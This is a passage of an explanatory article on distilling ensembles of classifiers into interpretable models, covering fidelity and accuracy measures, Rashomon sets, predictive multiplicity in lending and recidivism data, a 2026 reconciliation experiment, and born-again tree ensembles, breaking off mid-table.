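# Distilling an ensemble of models into one interpretable model

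## What distillation into an interpretable model means, and how loss is measured

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the predictions of another, the teacher. The teacher is usually accurate but large. Often it is an ensemble, which combines the predictions of several models by averaging or voting. An ensemble of 500 decision trees may predict loan defaults well, but no loan officer can follow 500 trees to find out why an applicant was refused. If a student small enough to read gives nearly the same predictions, the lender can use it instead.

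The student's predictions may differ from the teacher's (a loss of fidelity), and they may be wrong more often than the teacher's (a loss of accuracy). A student can lose a lot of fidelity but little accuracy, because the cases where it corrects the teacher's errors can offset the cases where it makes new ones.

### The models involved

A classifier takes recorded facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a class, such as ill or well. Most classifiers compute a probability for each class and return the most likely one. A training algorithm sets the classifier's rules to keep a loss small. The loss is a number that grows as the predictions get further from the actual outcomes in a set of past cases.

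A decision tree is a classifier in the form of a flowchart. A case enters at the top. Each internal node tests a variable ("age over 60?") and sends the case down one branch, until the case reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. A tree four tests deep has at most 15 internal nodes, and a person can trace any case through it in at most four steps.

Single trees are unstable, so a small change in the training data can produce a very different tree. Breiman (1996) made use of this instability in *Bagging Predictors*. Bagging draws many random samples from the training set, with replacement, and trains a model on each. It then averages the models' predictions if the outcome is a number and takes a vote if it is a class. A random forest is an ensemble of trees with further randomness in how each tree grows, usually because the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen variables at each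 node. The trees then vote, typically with equal weights, as *Benchmarking Random Forest Regression* (2003) describes. Boosting trains models in sequence. After each round, the algorithm gives more weight to the cases with large errors and trains the next model on the reweighted cases. The final prediction is a weighted sum of all the models' predictions. *The Generalization Paradox of Ensembles* (2020), a white paper from the data consultancy Elder Research, reduces all such methods to two steps, building varied models and combining their estimates.

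How an ensemble combines its members' predictions can change the result. A soft vote averages their predicted probabilities. If three models estimate a patient's risk of illness at 0.9, 0.45 and 0.45, the average is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble predicts illness, although two of the three models would predict no illness on their own.

An additive model sums a constant and a separate contribution from each variable, such as age or blood pressure. A reader can plot each variable's contribution as a curve and see what any value of that variable adds, whatever the values of the other variables. Points scores like those used in hospitals are additive models with whole-number contributions. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend additive models for continuous data with little interaction between variables, trees and rule lists for categorical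 data with complex interactions, and points scores where people need to memorise the model.

All of these count as interpretable models if a person can read the whole path from input to prediction. That depends on size as well as form, since a tree with 2,000 leaves is too large for people to read in practice. Rudin and colleagues doubt that interpretability has a single best definition, and treat it as a set of constraints that differ between domains.

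### The Rashomon set

Many good models can also be of interest without anyone combining them. Leo Breiman, the statistician behind bagging, observed that most finite data sets admit many different models of about the same accuracy. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same events. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the corresponding set as follows:

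```
R(F, θ) = { f in F :  L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }
```

Here F is a class of models (such as all trees of depth four), L(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, f* is the model in F with the lowest loss, and θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. If the best tree misclassifies 10% of the training cases and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every tree in the class that misclassifies 11% or fewer. The set therefore depends on the data, the class, the loss and the tolerance, so referring to "the" Rashomon set of a problem makes little sense without stating all four.

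Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance, such as a flowchart that an emergency room already uses, rather than from the model that does best on the sample, as Semenova and colleagues do.

Equally accurate models in the same Rashomon set can give different predictions for the same person, which is called predictive multiplicity. With two classes, exactly one model is wrong whenever two models disagree, so a model with 10% errors and a model with 11% errors can disagree on up to 21% of cases. Semenova and colleagues see an opportunity in having many accurate models, because a large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple one, which would make a complex teacher unnecessary.

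### The training objective

Rudin and colleagues write the training of an interpretable model as a minimisation: the average loss on the observed outcomes, plus a constant C times a penalty for being hard to read, sometimes with a hard limit as well. Distillation keeps that form and puts the teacher's output where the outcome was:

```
choose s in S to minimise   (1/m) · Σ d( T(x_j), s(x_j) )  +  C · size(s)
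```

S is the class of readable models from which the student s must come, T is the teacher, and d measures the distance between their outputs. The distillation data, x_1 to x_m, are the inputs on which the modeller queries the teacher. The average distance over these inputs estimates the expected distance over the population from which they come. C is the penalty for size. If d counts disagreements and C is 0.002 per leaf, adding a leaf is worthwhile only if it removes more than two disagreements per 1,000 cases.

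The formula does not use observed outcomes, though some methods add the original labelled cases to the distillation data. The modeller can therefore use any inputs for which the teacher returns a prediction, including synthetic ones, and as many as computing resources allow. However, the formula measures agreement only on those inputs. If the synthetic cases include combinations of values that no real person has, the student uses part of its limited size to match the teacher on cases that do not matter.

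A student model can be more accurate when trained on a teacher's predictions than when trained on the real outcomes. Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* reports an example from speech recognition, where an ensemble of nine deep neural networks misidentified 18.5% of speech sounds. A large network with a single non-linear hidden layer had an error rate of 23.6% when trained on the original labels and 20.0% when trained on the ensemble's outputs. Ba and Caruana suggest that a teacher can filter out some wrong labels and replace yes-or-no targets with graded ones that are easier to fit. Their student had about 180 million parameters, so the result supports distillation as a training method but is not direct evidence that a 15-node tree would gain as much.

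The formula also does not specify how to find the best student. Finding the best small tree or rule list can be computationally intractable, and most methods add one split at a time and never revisit it. When a student matches its teacher badly, the class of readable models may be too small to contain a good copy, or the search may have missed one.

### Origins

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, treats a neural network as a black box, whereas the usual approach in the mid-1990s was to analyse its internal units. Their algorithm, TREPAN, labels the training cases with the network's predictions and grows a tree to fit those labels. An ordinary tree algorithm has few cases to work with towards the bottom of the tree. TREPAN generates extra cases that satisfy all the tests on the path so far, queries the network for their labels,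 and uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. It draws each variable separately from its own distribution, so apart from those tests the synthetic cases ignore correlations between variables. It always expands the node with the highest product of the share of cases that reach the node and the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. In the experiments it stopped at 15 internal nodes. On a task of recognising protein-coding regions in DNA, its trees averaged 10 internal nodes and 91.4% accuracy, while those of C4.5, a standard tree learner trained on the observed labels, had 155 nodes and 90.3% accuracy. TREPAN's individual tests were more complex, since one node may require, say, at least two of three conditions to hold, but its trees still had less than a quarter as many conditions in total.

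Breiman and Nong Shang applied the idea to ensembles in 1996 with born-again trees, single trees grown to stand in for many. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) reused the name for a stricter goal, finding the smallest single tree that reproduces an ensemble exactly. Domingos (1998) proposed combined multiple models, which generates a large number of artificial cases, labels them with a bagged ensemble, adds the original cases, and runs the base learner again on the enlarged set. Across 26 data sets, the resulting rule sets kept on average 60% of bagging's accuracy gain over a single run and were typically two to six times the size of an ordinary rule set. Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil worked on the problem in 2006 to reduce storage and increase speed, and called their approach model compression. They trained small neural networks on an ensemble's scores for unlabelled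 data, and Ba and Caruana report that the networks were often as accurate as the ensemble with a thousandth of the parameters. These networks were compact but not readable, and much of the later work on distillation is closer in purpose to model compression than to Craven and Shavlik's work.

### Measures of fidelity

Accuracy is the share of cases on which a model's prediction matches the observed outcome. Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the share of test cases on which the tree predicts the same class as the network. Measuring fidelity doesn't require outcomes, so a bank can measure it on this morning's loan applications, but it can't measure accuracy until the loans fall due. High fidelity doesn't imply high accuracy, because a student with perfect fidelity also repeats all of the teacher's mistakes.

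Agreement on labels discards the probabilities. Where these matter, a common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums over the classes k:

```
KL = Σ p_T(k) · ln( p_T(k) / p_S(k) )
```

Here p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate, most steeply where the student gives a low probability to a class that the teacher gives a high one. KL divergence can rank students in the opposite order from label agreement. If the teacher's probability of default is 0.90 and the student's is 0.60, both predict default and the divergence is 0.226. If the teacher's is 0.52 and the student's is 0.48, they predict different classes, but the divergence is only 0.003.

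For scores and other numerical outputs, R squared measures how closely the student matches the teacher. It is one minus the ratio of the student's mean squared error, measured against the teacher's scores, to the variance of those scores. A value of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the student does no better than predicting the teacher's average score for every case. For the same error, R squared is lower when the teacher's scores vary less. A student with a root mean squared error of 0.1 has an R squared of 0.89 if the teacher's scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, but 0.56 if the standard deviation is 0.15.

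The choice of distance affects training as well as reporting. A teacher network might give one unlikely class a probability of 0.00004 and another 0.000000002. The first is 20,000 times as likely as the second, but a student trained on probabilities will treat both as zero. Ba and Caruana found that squared error on the logits, the log-scale scores from which a network computes its probabilities, worked better than KL divergence or squared error on the probabilities. Another remedy is to soften the teacher's probabilities with a parameter called a temperature.

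### How disagreements turn into errors

Take a problem with two classes. Where student and teacher agree, they are both right or both wrong, so these cases add the same number of errors to each. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right. Either the student corrects a mistake of the teacher's, or it spoils a right answer. Hence:

```
student errors = teacher errors − corrections + spoilings
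disagreements  = corrections + spoilings
```

(With three or more classes the two can disagree and both be wrong. The top line still holds, but corrections and spoilings no longer account for every disagreement.)

Suppose a teacher errs on 100 of 1,000 cases and the student disagrees with it on 80, so fidelity is 92%. If the student corrects 30 of the teacher's errors and gets 50 cases wrong that the teacher got right, it makes 100 − 30 + 50 = 120 errors, and its accuracy is 88% against the teacher's 90%. If it corrects 50 errors and adds 30, it makes 80 errors and its accuracy is 92%, with the same fidelity. Its accuracy would be 98% if all 80 disagreements were corrections and 82% if all were new errors. Fidelity therefore limits how far the student's accuracy can differ from the teacher's, but whether it is higher or lower depends on which cases they disagree on.

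If they fell at random, they would do almost pure harm. A teacher that is right nine times in ten offers few mistakes to correct, so 80 random disagreements would bring about 8 corrections and 72 spoilings, and accuracy would drop to 83.6%. Real students tend to do better than that. Craven and Shavlik reported the networks' accuracy, the trees' accuracy and the fidelity between them for four tasks. If one takes each task as a two-class problem, the identity yields the corrections and spoilings, which they did not report:

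| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Corrections (share of all cases) | Spoilings (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 1.60% | 4.30% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 5.65% | 8.65% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 2.45% | 5.15% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 1.35% | 2.75% |

The trees for DNA promoters disagreed with their networks more than twice as often as the trees for heart disease did, but lost almost the same accuracy (3.0 points against 2.7). On every task, the tree was right in 27% to 40% of the disagreements, while the networks were wrong on only 6% to 16% of all cases, so the disagreements must have clustered where the networks were least reliable. This would happen if small trees disagreed with their networks mostly near the boundary between the classes, though the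 published averages are not enough to confirm this.

### Replacing the teacher or explaining it

A student model can replace its teacher, or it can serve as a surrogate, an interpretable model used to explain a teacher that remains in use. Both are trained the same way, but low fidelity means something different in each case.

When the student replaces the teacher, its predictions are the decisions, and the readable path through it is the actual reason for each decision. The student should then be judged by its accuracy. The student that corrects 50 of the teacher's errors and gets 30 of the teacher's correct predictions wrong is the better model, and the 80 disagreements are not a defect. But the student may treat some group of patients or borrowers differently from the teacher, so the teacher's validation results for that group do not carry over, and the student has to be tested separately.

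When the student is used as a surrogate, the teacher still makes the decisions, so in each of the 80 disagreements the student explains a decision the teacher did not make. This is a problem even in the 50 cases where the student was right. If the teacher refused an applicant whom the tree would have accepted, she can't learn from the tree why she was refused.

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can rely on different variables from its teacher. Suppose that every applicant in the data with a short credit history is under 25, and that every applicant under 25 has a short credit history. A surrogate that tests age will then have 100% fidelity to a teacher that tests credit history, and the lender who reads it will conclude that the lender's own model discriminates by age. Structural similarity is the extent to which the student relies on the same variables as the teacher, and here it is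 low. Rudin and colleagues argue that something similar happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that United States courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation to COMPAS in which race was an important variable and, on their account, wrongly inferred that race was important to COMPAS itself.

Fisher and colleagues tried to avoid that inference by studying a whole Rashomon set of models that predict the COMPAS score about equally well. They measured each model's reliance on a variable by dividing its loss after scrambling the variable by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that the loss doubles. The set gives a range of possible reliance instead of a single figure. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that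 at least one well-performing model in their class relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does, and nobody outside the company can check that assumption. In later work, Rudin and colleagues still called the score's dependence on race unclear.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, use separate terms for the two uses. They use "transparency" for models that a person can inspect directly, and "explainability" for techniques applied after a model is built, including surrogates, whose results can be misleading, unstable or open to manipulation. They still see a place for such techniques where a transparent model is not feasible. Whether that is the case for the tabular records common in credit and criminal justice is disputed, largely because of disagreement about how much accuracy a readable replacement would lose.

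### Data sets that recur

Much of the evidence comes from a few public data sets. The COMPAS data contain criminal records from Broward County, Florida, each defendant's COMPAS score, and whether police arrested the defendant again within two years. The data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, contain anonymised applications for home-equity credit lines and whether the borrower fell seriously behind on payments. The Adult data are an extract from the 1994 United States census, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The name COMPAS refers to both the score and the records, so it matters whether the teacher in each experiment is the proprietary score or a model that researchers trained on the rearrests.

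## Making 25 good models agree before distilling them: the reconciliation experiment of 2026

Distillation needs a teacher that gives one prediction per case, but a Rashomon set gives one for each of its models. A soft vote averages these predictions without changing the models. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) instead edit the predictions of 25 accurate models until they nearly agree. They propose distilling the resulting predictions into a single interpretable model, but they did not do this.

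### Why disagreement between good models matters

Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models. One predicts that an applicant will default, and the other that she will repay. The lender happens to use the first model and refuses her. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask why anyone should have to accept an adverse prediction when an equally accurate model would treat them better, and warn of a "crisis in justifiability". Meyer et al. (2024) treat this as a question of procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is made, whatever its outcome. Collecting more records will not remove the problem entirely, since *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a proof that multiplicity is inevitable with finite data.

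*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced two measures of disagreement among good models. Both compare a baseline model, usually the most accurate in its class, with the other models in the Rashomon set. Ambiguity is the share of cases on which at least one of these other models gives a different prediction from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of cases on which any single model's predictions differ from the baseline's.

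Their smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25, one group for each combination of two yes-or-no variables. The outcome occurs when exactly one of the variables is "yes". A linear classifier, which adds up weighted variables and compares the sum with a threshold, can get at most three groups right. Four such classifiers each misclassify a different group, so each is 75% accurate. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, which makes the discrepancy 50%. The ambiguity is 100%, because everyone's prediction depends on which classifier the modeller picks.

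Using COMPAS records to predict rearrest for any crime, Marx and colleagues found a linear classifier that was one percentage point less accurate than the best one but gave a different prediction for 17% of people. Ambiguity, the share of people whose prediction changes under at least one classifier within that tolerance, was 44%. Across eight recidivism data sets, it ranged from 4% to 53%. Ambiguity can also differ by race. For violent rearrest, 72.9% of African-American defendants had conflicting predictions, compared with 37.2% of white defendants.

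Marx and colleagues computed these figures by exact optimisation over all linear classifiers. When they instead trained 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings, as a practitioner might, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A pool of models from ordinary training, like the 25 in the 2026 experiment, can therefore miss most of the multiplicity in a problem.

### Disagreement as evidence of error

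Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) that two equally accurate models with widely conflicting predictions cannot both be as good as possible. Across all the cases where model A's probability exceeds model B's by more than some threshold ε, A's average prediction is also more than ε above B's. The observed share of positive outcomes can't match both averages, so at least one model must be wrong by ε/2 or more. With enough cases, the observed share shows which model is wrong.

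The repair, or patch, adds the same amount Δ to all of that model's predictions in the region, so that their average equals the observed share. Roth and colleagues measure error with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded 1 or 0). Lower is better, and the patch reduces it by an exact amount:

```
fall in Brier score = μ · Δ²
```

Here μ is the share of cases that lie in the region. If the region holds 10% of cases, A's average prediction there is 0.70, and 40% of those people had the outcome, then Δ is −0.30 and the patch lowers A's Brier score by 0.009. The score can't go below zero, so the patching must end, and it ends only when the models differ by more than ε on less than a chosen share α of cases.

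On this account, multiplicity persists because modellers stay inside a fixed class, such as linear classifiers or trees of limited depth. Patching a model usually takes it outside its class. In the four-group example, a classifier outside the linear class classifies everyone correctly.

The procedure may not find it, though. One of the four linear classifiers predicts the outcome for all 50 people whose first variable is "yes", and another predicts it for none of them. Half of the 50 have the outcome. Patching moves both models' predictions to 0.5 for all 50 people and halves each model's Brier score, from 0.25 to 0.125. The procedure then stops because the two models agree. Roth and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee only agreement, not truth.

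In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) tested the reconciliation procedure, whose original results had been proved without an experiment. They ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models that had similar accuracy but whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. The procedure always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit was never below 344, and disagreement nearly always fell to zero. To handle more than two models, they reconciled one pair, kept one of the results, reconciled it with a third model, and so on. The order of the models affected the final error. On the Adult data, one order gave a mean squared error of 0.155 and another gave 0.146.

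### Three ways to edit the predictions

Haghighat and colleagues combine a version of this procedure with two others. All three use a validation set, a group of cases with known outcomes that the modeller keeps out of training.

Outlier correction changes recorded outcomes in the training and validation data that are far from the average of the 25 models' predictions, such as a default by a borrower whose risk the models put near zero. For a training case, it flips the label, so the default becomes a repayment, and the modeller then retrains all the models. For a validation case, it replaces the label with the average prediction. In the experiment, tuning led to flipping 2% of the training labels, or about 74 people's labels on COMPAS. The rationale is that models disagree more when they fit outcomes that no good model can predict. But a surprising outcome can be recorded correctly. If the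 models give ten people a 10% risk each, we should expect one of them to default. The procedure doesn't change the test labels, so the reported accuracy is still measured against real outcomes.

Local patching adjusts one model's prediction for one new case at a time. It finds the most similar validation cases (five, after tuning) and subtracts the model's prediction for each from its actual outcome. If more than 60% of these differences have the same sign, it averages the differences with that sign and adds the result to the model's prediction for the new case. It skips this adjustment if applying it to the similar validation cases would raise the model's Brier score on them.

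The test is meant to detect a model whose predictions are systematically too high or too low in some neighbourhood. It is cruder with yes-or-no outcomes, because a probability is always below an outcome of 1 and above an outcome of 0. The test therefore passes whenever four of the five neighbours share an outcome, almost regardless of what the model predicted. Suppose the model gives all five neighbours a risk of 0.5 and one of them defaulted. The patch of −0.5 lowers the new applicant's risk from 0.5 to 0. The neighbours' Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.20, so the patch is kept, although a risk of 0.2 would have fitted them better, with a score of 0.16.

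Pairwise reconciliation is the adaptation of Roth and colleagues' method:

1. Average the 25 models' predictions for each validation case. This consensus stays fixed throughout.
2. For each of the 300 possible pairs of models, compute the mean absolute difference between their predictions, and select the 10 or 40 pairs that are furthest apart.
3. For each selected pair, collect the cases on which one model is higher by more than ε (0.03 or 0.05), do the same for the other direction, and keep the larger group. Skip the pair if the group has fewer than 15 cases.
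4. Pick the model with the higher Brier score on that group as the faulty one.
5. Compute a shift for the faulty model and apply it provisionally. Accept it only if the model's Brier score on the group falls by more than 0.0001.
6. After accepting a shift, apply it also to every new case on which the same two models differ by more than ε in the same direction.

The rounds continue until the models are close enough, no further shift passes the test, or the procedure reaches a limit of 10 or 200 rounds. The shift has a closed form:

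```
z = λ · (ȳ − f̄) + (1 − λ) · (c̄ − f̄)
```

Here ȳ is the average observed outcome in the group, f̄ is the faulty model's average prediction, and c̄ is the average consensus. The weight λ sets how much the outcomes count relative to the consensus, and the experiment used 0.5. If 40% of the people in the group defaulted, the faulty model predicted 0.70 on average, and the consensus averaged 0.55, then z = 0.5 × (−0.30) + 0.5 × (−0.15) = −0.225.

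If no prediction hits the limits of 0 and 1, the effect on squared error depends only on the averages:

```
change = z² + 2z · (f̄ − ȳ) = 0.0506 − 0.1350 = −0.0844
```

The squared error on the group falls by about 0.084, far more than the required 0.0001, so the shift goes through.

The test blocks some shifts. For example, a model's predictions might average 0.50 in a group where 45% of people defaulted and the consensus is 0.60. The formula would shift the predictions by +0.025, towards the consensus and away from the actual default rate. This would raise squared error by about 0.003, so the procedure rejects the shift.

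Haghighat and colleagues describe the earlier method as correcting one model to be similar to the other, but Roth and colleagues' algorithm moves the faulty model to the observed average. In the example above, that would shift its predictions by −0.30 and reduce squared error by 0.09. The 2026 rule stops at an average prediction of 0.475, where the pulls towards 0.40 and 0.55 cancel, so a second pass over the same group would not move the model further. The model ends up more accurate and closer to its peers, but it still overestimates the group's risk by 0.075. Haghighat and colleagues also give no counterpart to the earlier theorem that guarantees agreement.

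### The experiment

The models came from five algorithm families: logistic regression, random forests, extra trees (more heavily randomised forests), gradient boosting and small neural networks. Haghighat and colleagues trained each family over a fixed grid of settings and kept the 25 models with the lowest Brier scores on the validation set. These models only approximate a Rashomon set, because nobody can list every good model across five families, although researchers can for small decision trees.

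The experiment used four data sets. Two were Adult, with 32,561 people, and COMPAS, with 6,172. The COMPAS models predict rearrest, not the proprietary score. The other two data sets come from the American Community Survey. Models for Folk Mobility (34,491 people) predict whether someone lived at the same address a year earlier, and models for Folk Travel (88,071 people) predict whether someone's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Each data set was split 60/20/20 into training, validation and test cases, and the results are averages over ten random seeds.

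The disagreement rate is the share of test cases on which two models' predictions differ by more than 0.05, averaged over all pairs. The 2026 paper also reports "ambiguity" and "discrepancy", but it redefines ambiguity as the average gap between the highest and lowest prediction for a case, and discrepancy as the largest average gap between any two models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) had kept both as shares of people whose risk estimates could change by at least a set amount. A fall in ambiguity in the 2026 paper is therefore not comparable with the 44% that Marx and colleagues found.

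The table gives the change in accuracy, then the change in the disagreement rate, both as percentages of the soft vote's values. For example, if the soft vote's accuracy is 80%, a change of +1% means an accuracy of 80.8%.

| Method | Adult | COMPAS | Folk Mobility | Folk Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | +0.37 / 0 | +0.43 / 0 | −0.06 / 0 | +2.61 / 0 |
| Local patching | −0.49 / −39.95 | −1.82 / −18.93 | −0.80 / −20.82 | −4.19 / −21.86 |
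| Pairwise reconciliation | +0.28 / −99.67 | −0.73 / −99.77 | +0.99 / −90.53 | +2.58 / −96.06 |
| Outlier correction and reconciliation | +0.32 / −67.20 | +0.26 / −57.10 | +0.88 / −57.67 | +2.36 / −57.08 |
| Reconciliation and local patching | −0.35 / −98.66 | −2.27 / −98.46 | −0.08 / −89.26 | −2.34 / −93.94 |
| All three | +0.25 / −98.77 | −0.74 / −99.03 | +0.91 / −87.69 | +2.42 / −95.59 |

Pairwise reconciliation removes 99.67% of the disagreement on Adult, while accuracy rises by 0.28%, and at least 90% on the other data sets. Accuracy drops by 0.73% on COMPAS and does not drop on three other data sets.

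Pairwise reconciliation is less impressive as a way to improve predictions. The best single model, chosen by validation accuracy, beats it on three of the four data sets, though only slightly on Adult and Folk Travel. Unfortunately, the results tables omit the Brier score, which the paper names as one of its two measures of predictive performance. Every accepted correction has to lower the Brier score on validation cases, and the test-set score would show whether those gains carried over.

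Reconciliation with local patching is less accurate than the soft vote on all four data sets, by 2.27% on COMPAS and 2.34% on Folk Travel. Haghighat and colleagues call the losses from patching unintuitive and suggest that five neighbours were too few. They still count this combination among the strongest overall because it improves neighbourhood agreement, which they measure as the average absolute difference between a prediction and the outcomes of the 30 nearest validation cases.

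That measure favours overconfident predictions. If 9 of an applicant's 30 neighbours defaulted, a prediction of 0.3 scores 0.42 and a prediction of 0 scores 0.30, where lower is better. Majority voting improves the measure more than any of the new methods on every data set, and its vote shares tend to be more extreme than averaged probabilities. On Adult, the improvement is 24.15% for majority voting and 13.96% for reconciliation with patching. The improvement in neighbourhood agreement is therefore weak evidence that patching makes predictions more reliable.

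Outlier correction seems to protect accuracy on COMPAS, but with it disagreement falls by only 57%, compared with over 99% without it. The paper does not explain why. Adding local patching brings the reduction back to 99%.

Another weakness is that the experiment uses one validation set to pick the 25 models, tune the settings, locate the disagreements, supply the outcomes for each correction and decide whether the correction passes. Roth and colleagues ask for fresh data that played no part in training the models. The 2026 experiment meets that requirement in the narrow sense, but it tests each shift on the same cases that produced it. In a group of 15 people with a true risk of 0.5, the observed share will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.13 by chance. A shift towards that chance result lowers the group's Brier score and will usually pass. The theory gives little assurance with so few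 cases. Even without constants and logarithmic factors, Roth and colleagues' sufficient sample size is 200,000 for α = 0.05 and ε = 0.2, while the COMPAS validation set has about 1,230 cases. COMPAS is also the only data set on which pairwise reconciliation lost accuracy. Overfitting would explain that, although one result on the smallest data set can't establish it.

### Why deployment needs a student

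Pairwise reconciliation produces 25 models and a list of corrections. A typical entry might subtract 0.225 from model 7's probability whenever it exceeds model 12's by more than 0.05. To score a new applicant, the lender has to run all 25 models and go through the list in order, because each correction changes the probabilities that later ones depend on. With 40 pairs per round and 200 rounds, the list could in principle have 8,000 entries. If the lender also uses local patching, it must keep the validation records and search them for every application.

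The lender can't keep just one of the corrected models either, even though they are nearly interchangeable after reconciliation on Adult, so that averaging them adds little. Whether model 7's correction applies to a given applicant depends on model 12's prediction, which may itself depend on corrections involving other models. The lender therefore has to keep all 25 running to preserve their agreement.

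A student trained on the reconciled predictions, such as a short tree or points score, would remove this burden. Haghighat and colleagues mention this in their abstract and give it one sentence in the body, as one of several options for deployment. They don't train a student, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement it would preserve.

Reconciliation pulls extreme predictions together, which may give the student a smoother target than any single model would. But each correction starts abruptly where two models' predictions differ by more than ε, and a small tree that splits on age, income and debt may be unable to follow that boundary. A student with 92% fidelity would give 8% of applicants a decision that the reconciled models don't support. Those applicants would still have the original complaint that an equally good model would have decided otherwise.

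### Keeping the ensemble as it is

An alternative is to leave the disagreement in place and combine the models' predictions without editing any model. A Rashomon ensemble does this with the models in a Rashomon set, as the soft vote does in the 2026 experiment. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, tested whether such ensembles make predictions more stable, meaning less likely to change when one case is removed from the training data. Their main application was assigning causes of death from interviews with relatives.

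Edelhertz and colleagues found that a Rashomon ensemble can stabilise an unstable classifier, but only if its members disagree enough, which is not guaranteed. Models that use different variables carrying identical information make the same predictions, so averaging them does not improve stability. They conclude that Rashomon ensembles are promising but not yet a general substitute for subbagging, a variant of bagging that trains each model on a smaller sample drawn without replacement.

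An ensemble therefore benefits from the disagreement that reconciliation removes, because differences between its members cancel their errors each time it makes a prediction. In reconciliation, the modeller uses those differences while building the system to find where the errors are.

In a direct comparison by Behzad and colleagues, sequential reconciliation had a lower mean squared error than a majority vote, by 0.032 on average, but a higher one than simple averaging, by 0.130. When the researchers replaced models one by one with random predictors, two or three replacements spoiled the majority vote or average, while sequential reconciliation held up until no real model was left. That robustness matters less when all 25 models have passed a quality check. A lender who wants accurate scores and doesn't need the models to agree can reasonably use the soft vote, which is much simpler. But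 averaging hides how much the models disagreed, which can matter when a student has only the average to learn from.

### Whether edited agreement hides arbitrary decisions

Reconciliation might not reassure the applicant who was refused a loan. She can no longer point to a model that would have accepted her, because the lender has edited that model to agree with the others. The lender has learned nothing new about her, so her case is as uncertain as it was before.

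Haghighat and colleagues answer that each accepted shift must reduce the faulty model's error on real validation outcomes, so the models converge because they become less biased. They describe the resulting consensus as harder to challenge than any single model. Roth and colleagues go further, arguing that if two equally accurate models disagree about many people, the disagreement can be used to build a better model, and a lender who ignores it is refusing to correct a known error.

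This is a good reply to the objection that the editing is cosmetic. If a model predicted 0.70 for a group in which 40% defaulted, it was wrong about that group, and neither the applicant nor the lender has a claim to a demonstrably wrong model's prediction. But the reply is about groups, not individuals. The shift is the same for everyone in the region, and the outcomes show that 40% of them defaulted without showing which 40%. In the four-group example, two models that disagreed about 50 people end up agreeing on 0.5 for each of them, although only 25 have the outcome.

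The requirement to reduce error also allows many different shifts, and with λ at 0.5, half of the weight goes to what the other models predict. Working on the largest disagreements first removes the arbitrary order that affected Behzad and colleagues' results, but the team still has to choose λ, ε and the 25 models. A second team with another pool might reach a different consensus, and the applicant could then compare the two. Roth and colleagues would tell the teams to reconcile again. The 2026 paper does not test how far apart the two consensuses would be.

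Roth and colleagues discuss a man they call Kasey, who is among the 1% on whom two models still disagree after reconciliation. They suggest sending such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours him, which is feasible because there are so few. Marx and colleagues would act earlier, by having developers report multiplicity alongside the error rate so that the people affected can contest the choice of model. They oppose any general rule for resolving multiplicity, but suggest that developers consider giving people with conflicting predictions the favourable one, or not deploying the model at all.

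Both remedies require knowing which applicants the models disagreed about, and reconciliation overwrites that information unless someone saves it. This would be easy while the 25 models are still running, since the lender has to compute their original predictions anyway and could store the gap between the highest and lowest for each applicant. A student trained only on the reconciled predictions would not output this gap, so the lender would have to train a second output to predict it or keep the old models for reviewing disputed refusals.

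## Converting a random forest into one tree with no loss of fidelity

The 25 models in the reconciliation experiment include logistic regressions and neural networks, whose probabilities change gradually as a variable changes, so a tree can only approximate them. The trees in a random forest change their predictions only at fixed thresholds, such as age 30, so a single tree that uses the same thresholds can match the forest on every possible input if it is large enough. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Thibaut Vidal, Toni Pacheco and Maximilian Schiffer give an algorithm that finds the smallest such tree.

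The single tree matches the forest only in the class it predicts. A vote of 6 to 4 for default and a vote of 10 to 0 both become a leaf marked "default". A lender who sets interest rates by the share of votes would still need the forest.

### Cells and regions

Take a forest of three trees that predicts default from an applicant's age and existing debt. The first tree predicts default if the debt is above $20,000, the second if the applicant is under 30, and the third if the debt is above $40,000. The forest predicts default when at least two trees do.

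Age has one threshold and debt has two, so they divide all possible applicants into 2 × 3 = 6 boxes, called cells. Everyone in a cell gives the same answer to every test and so gets the same prediction:

| | Debt up to $20,000 | $20,000 to $40,000 | Above $40,000 |
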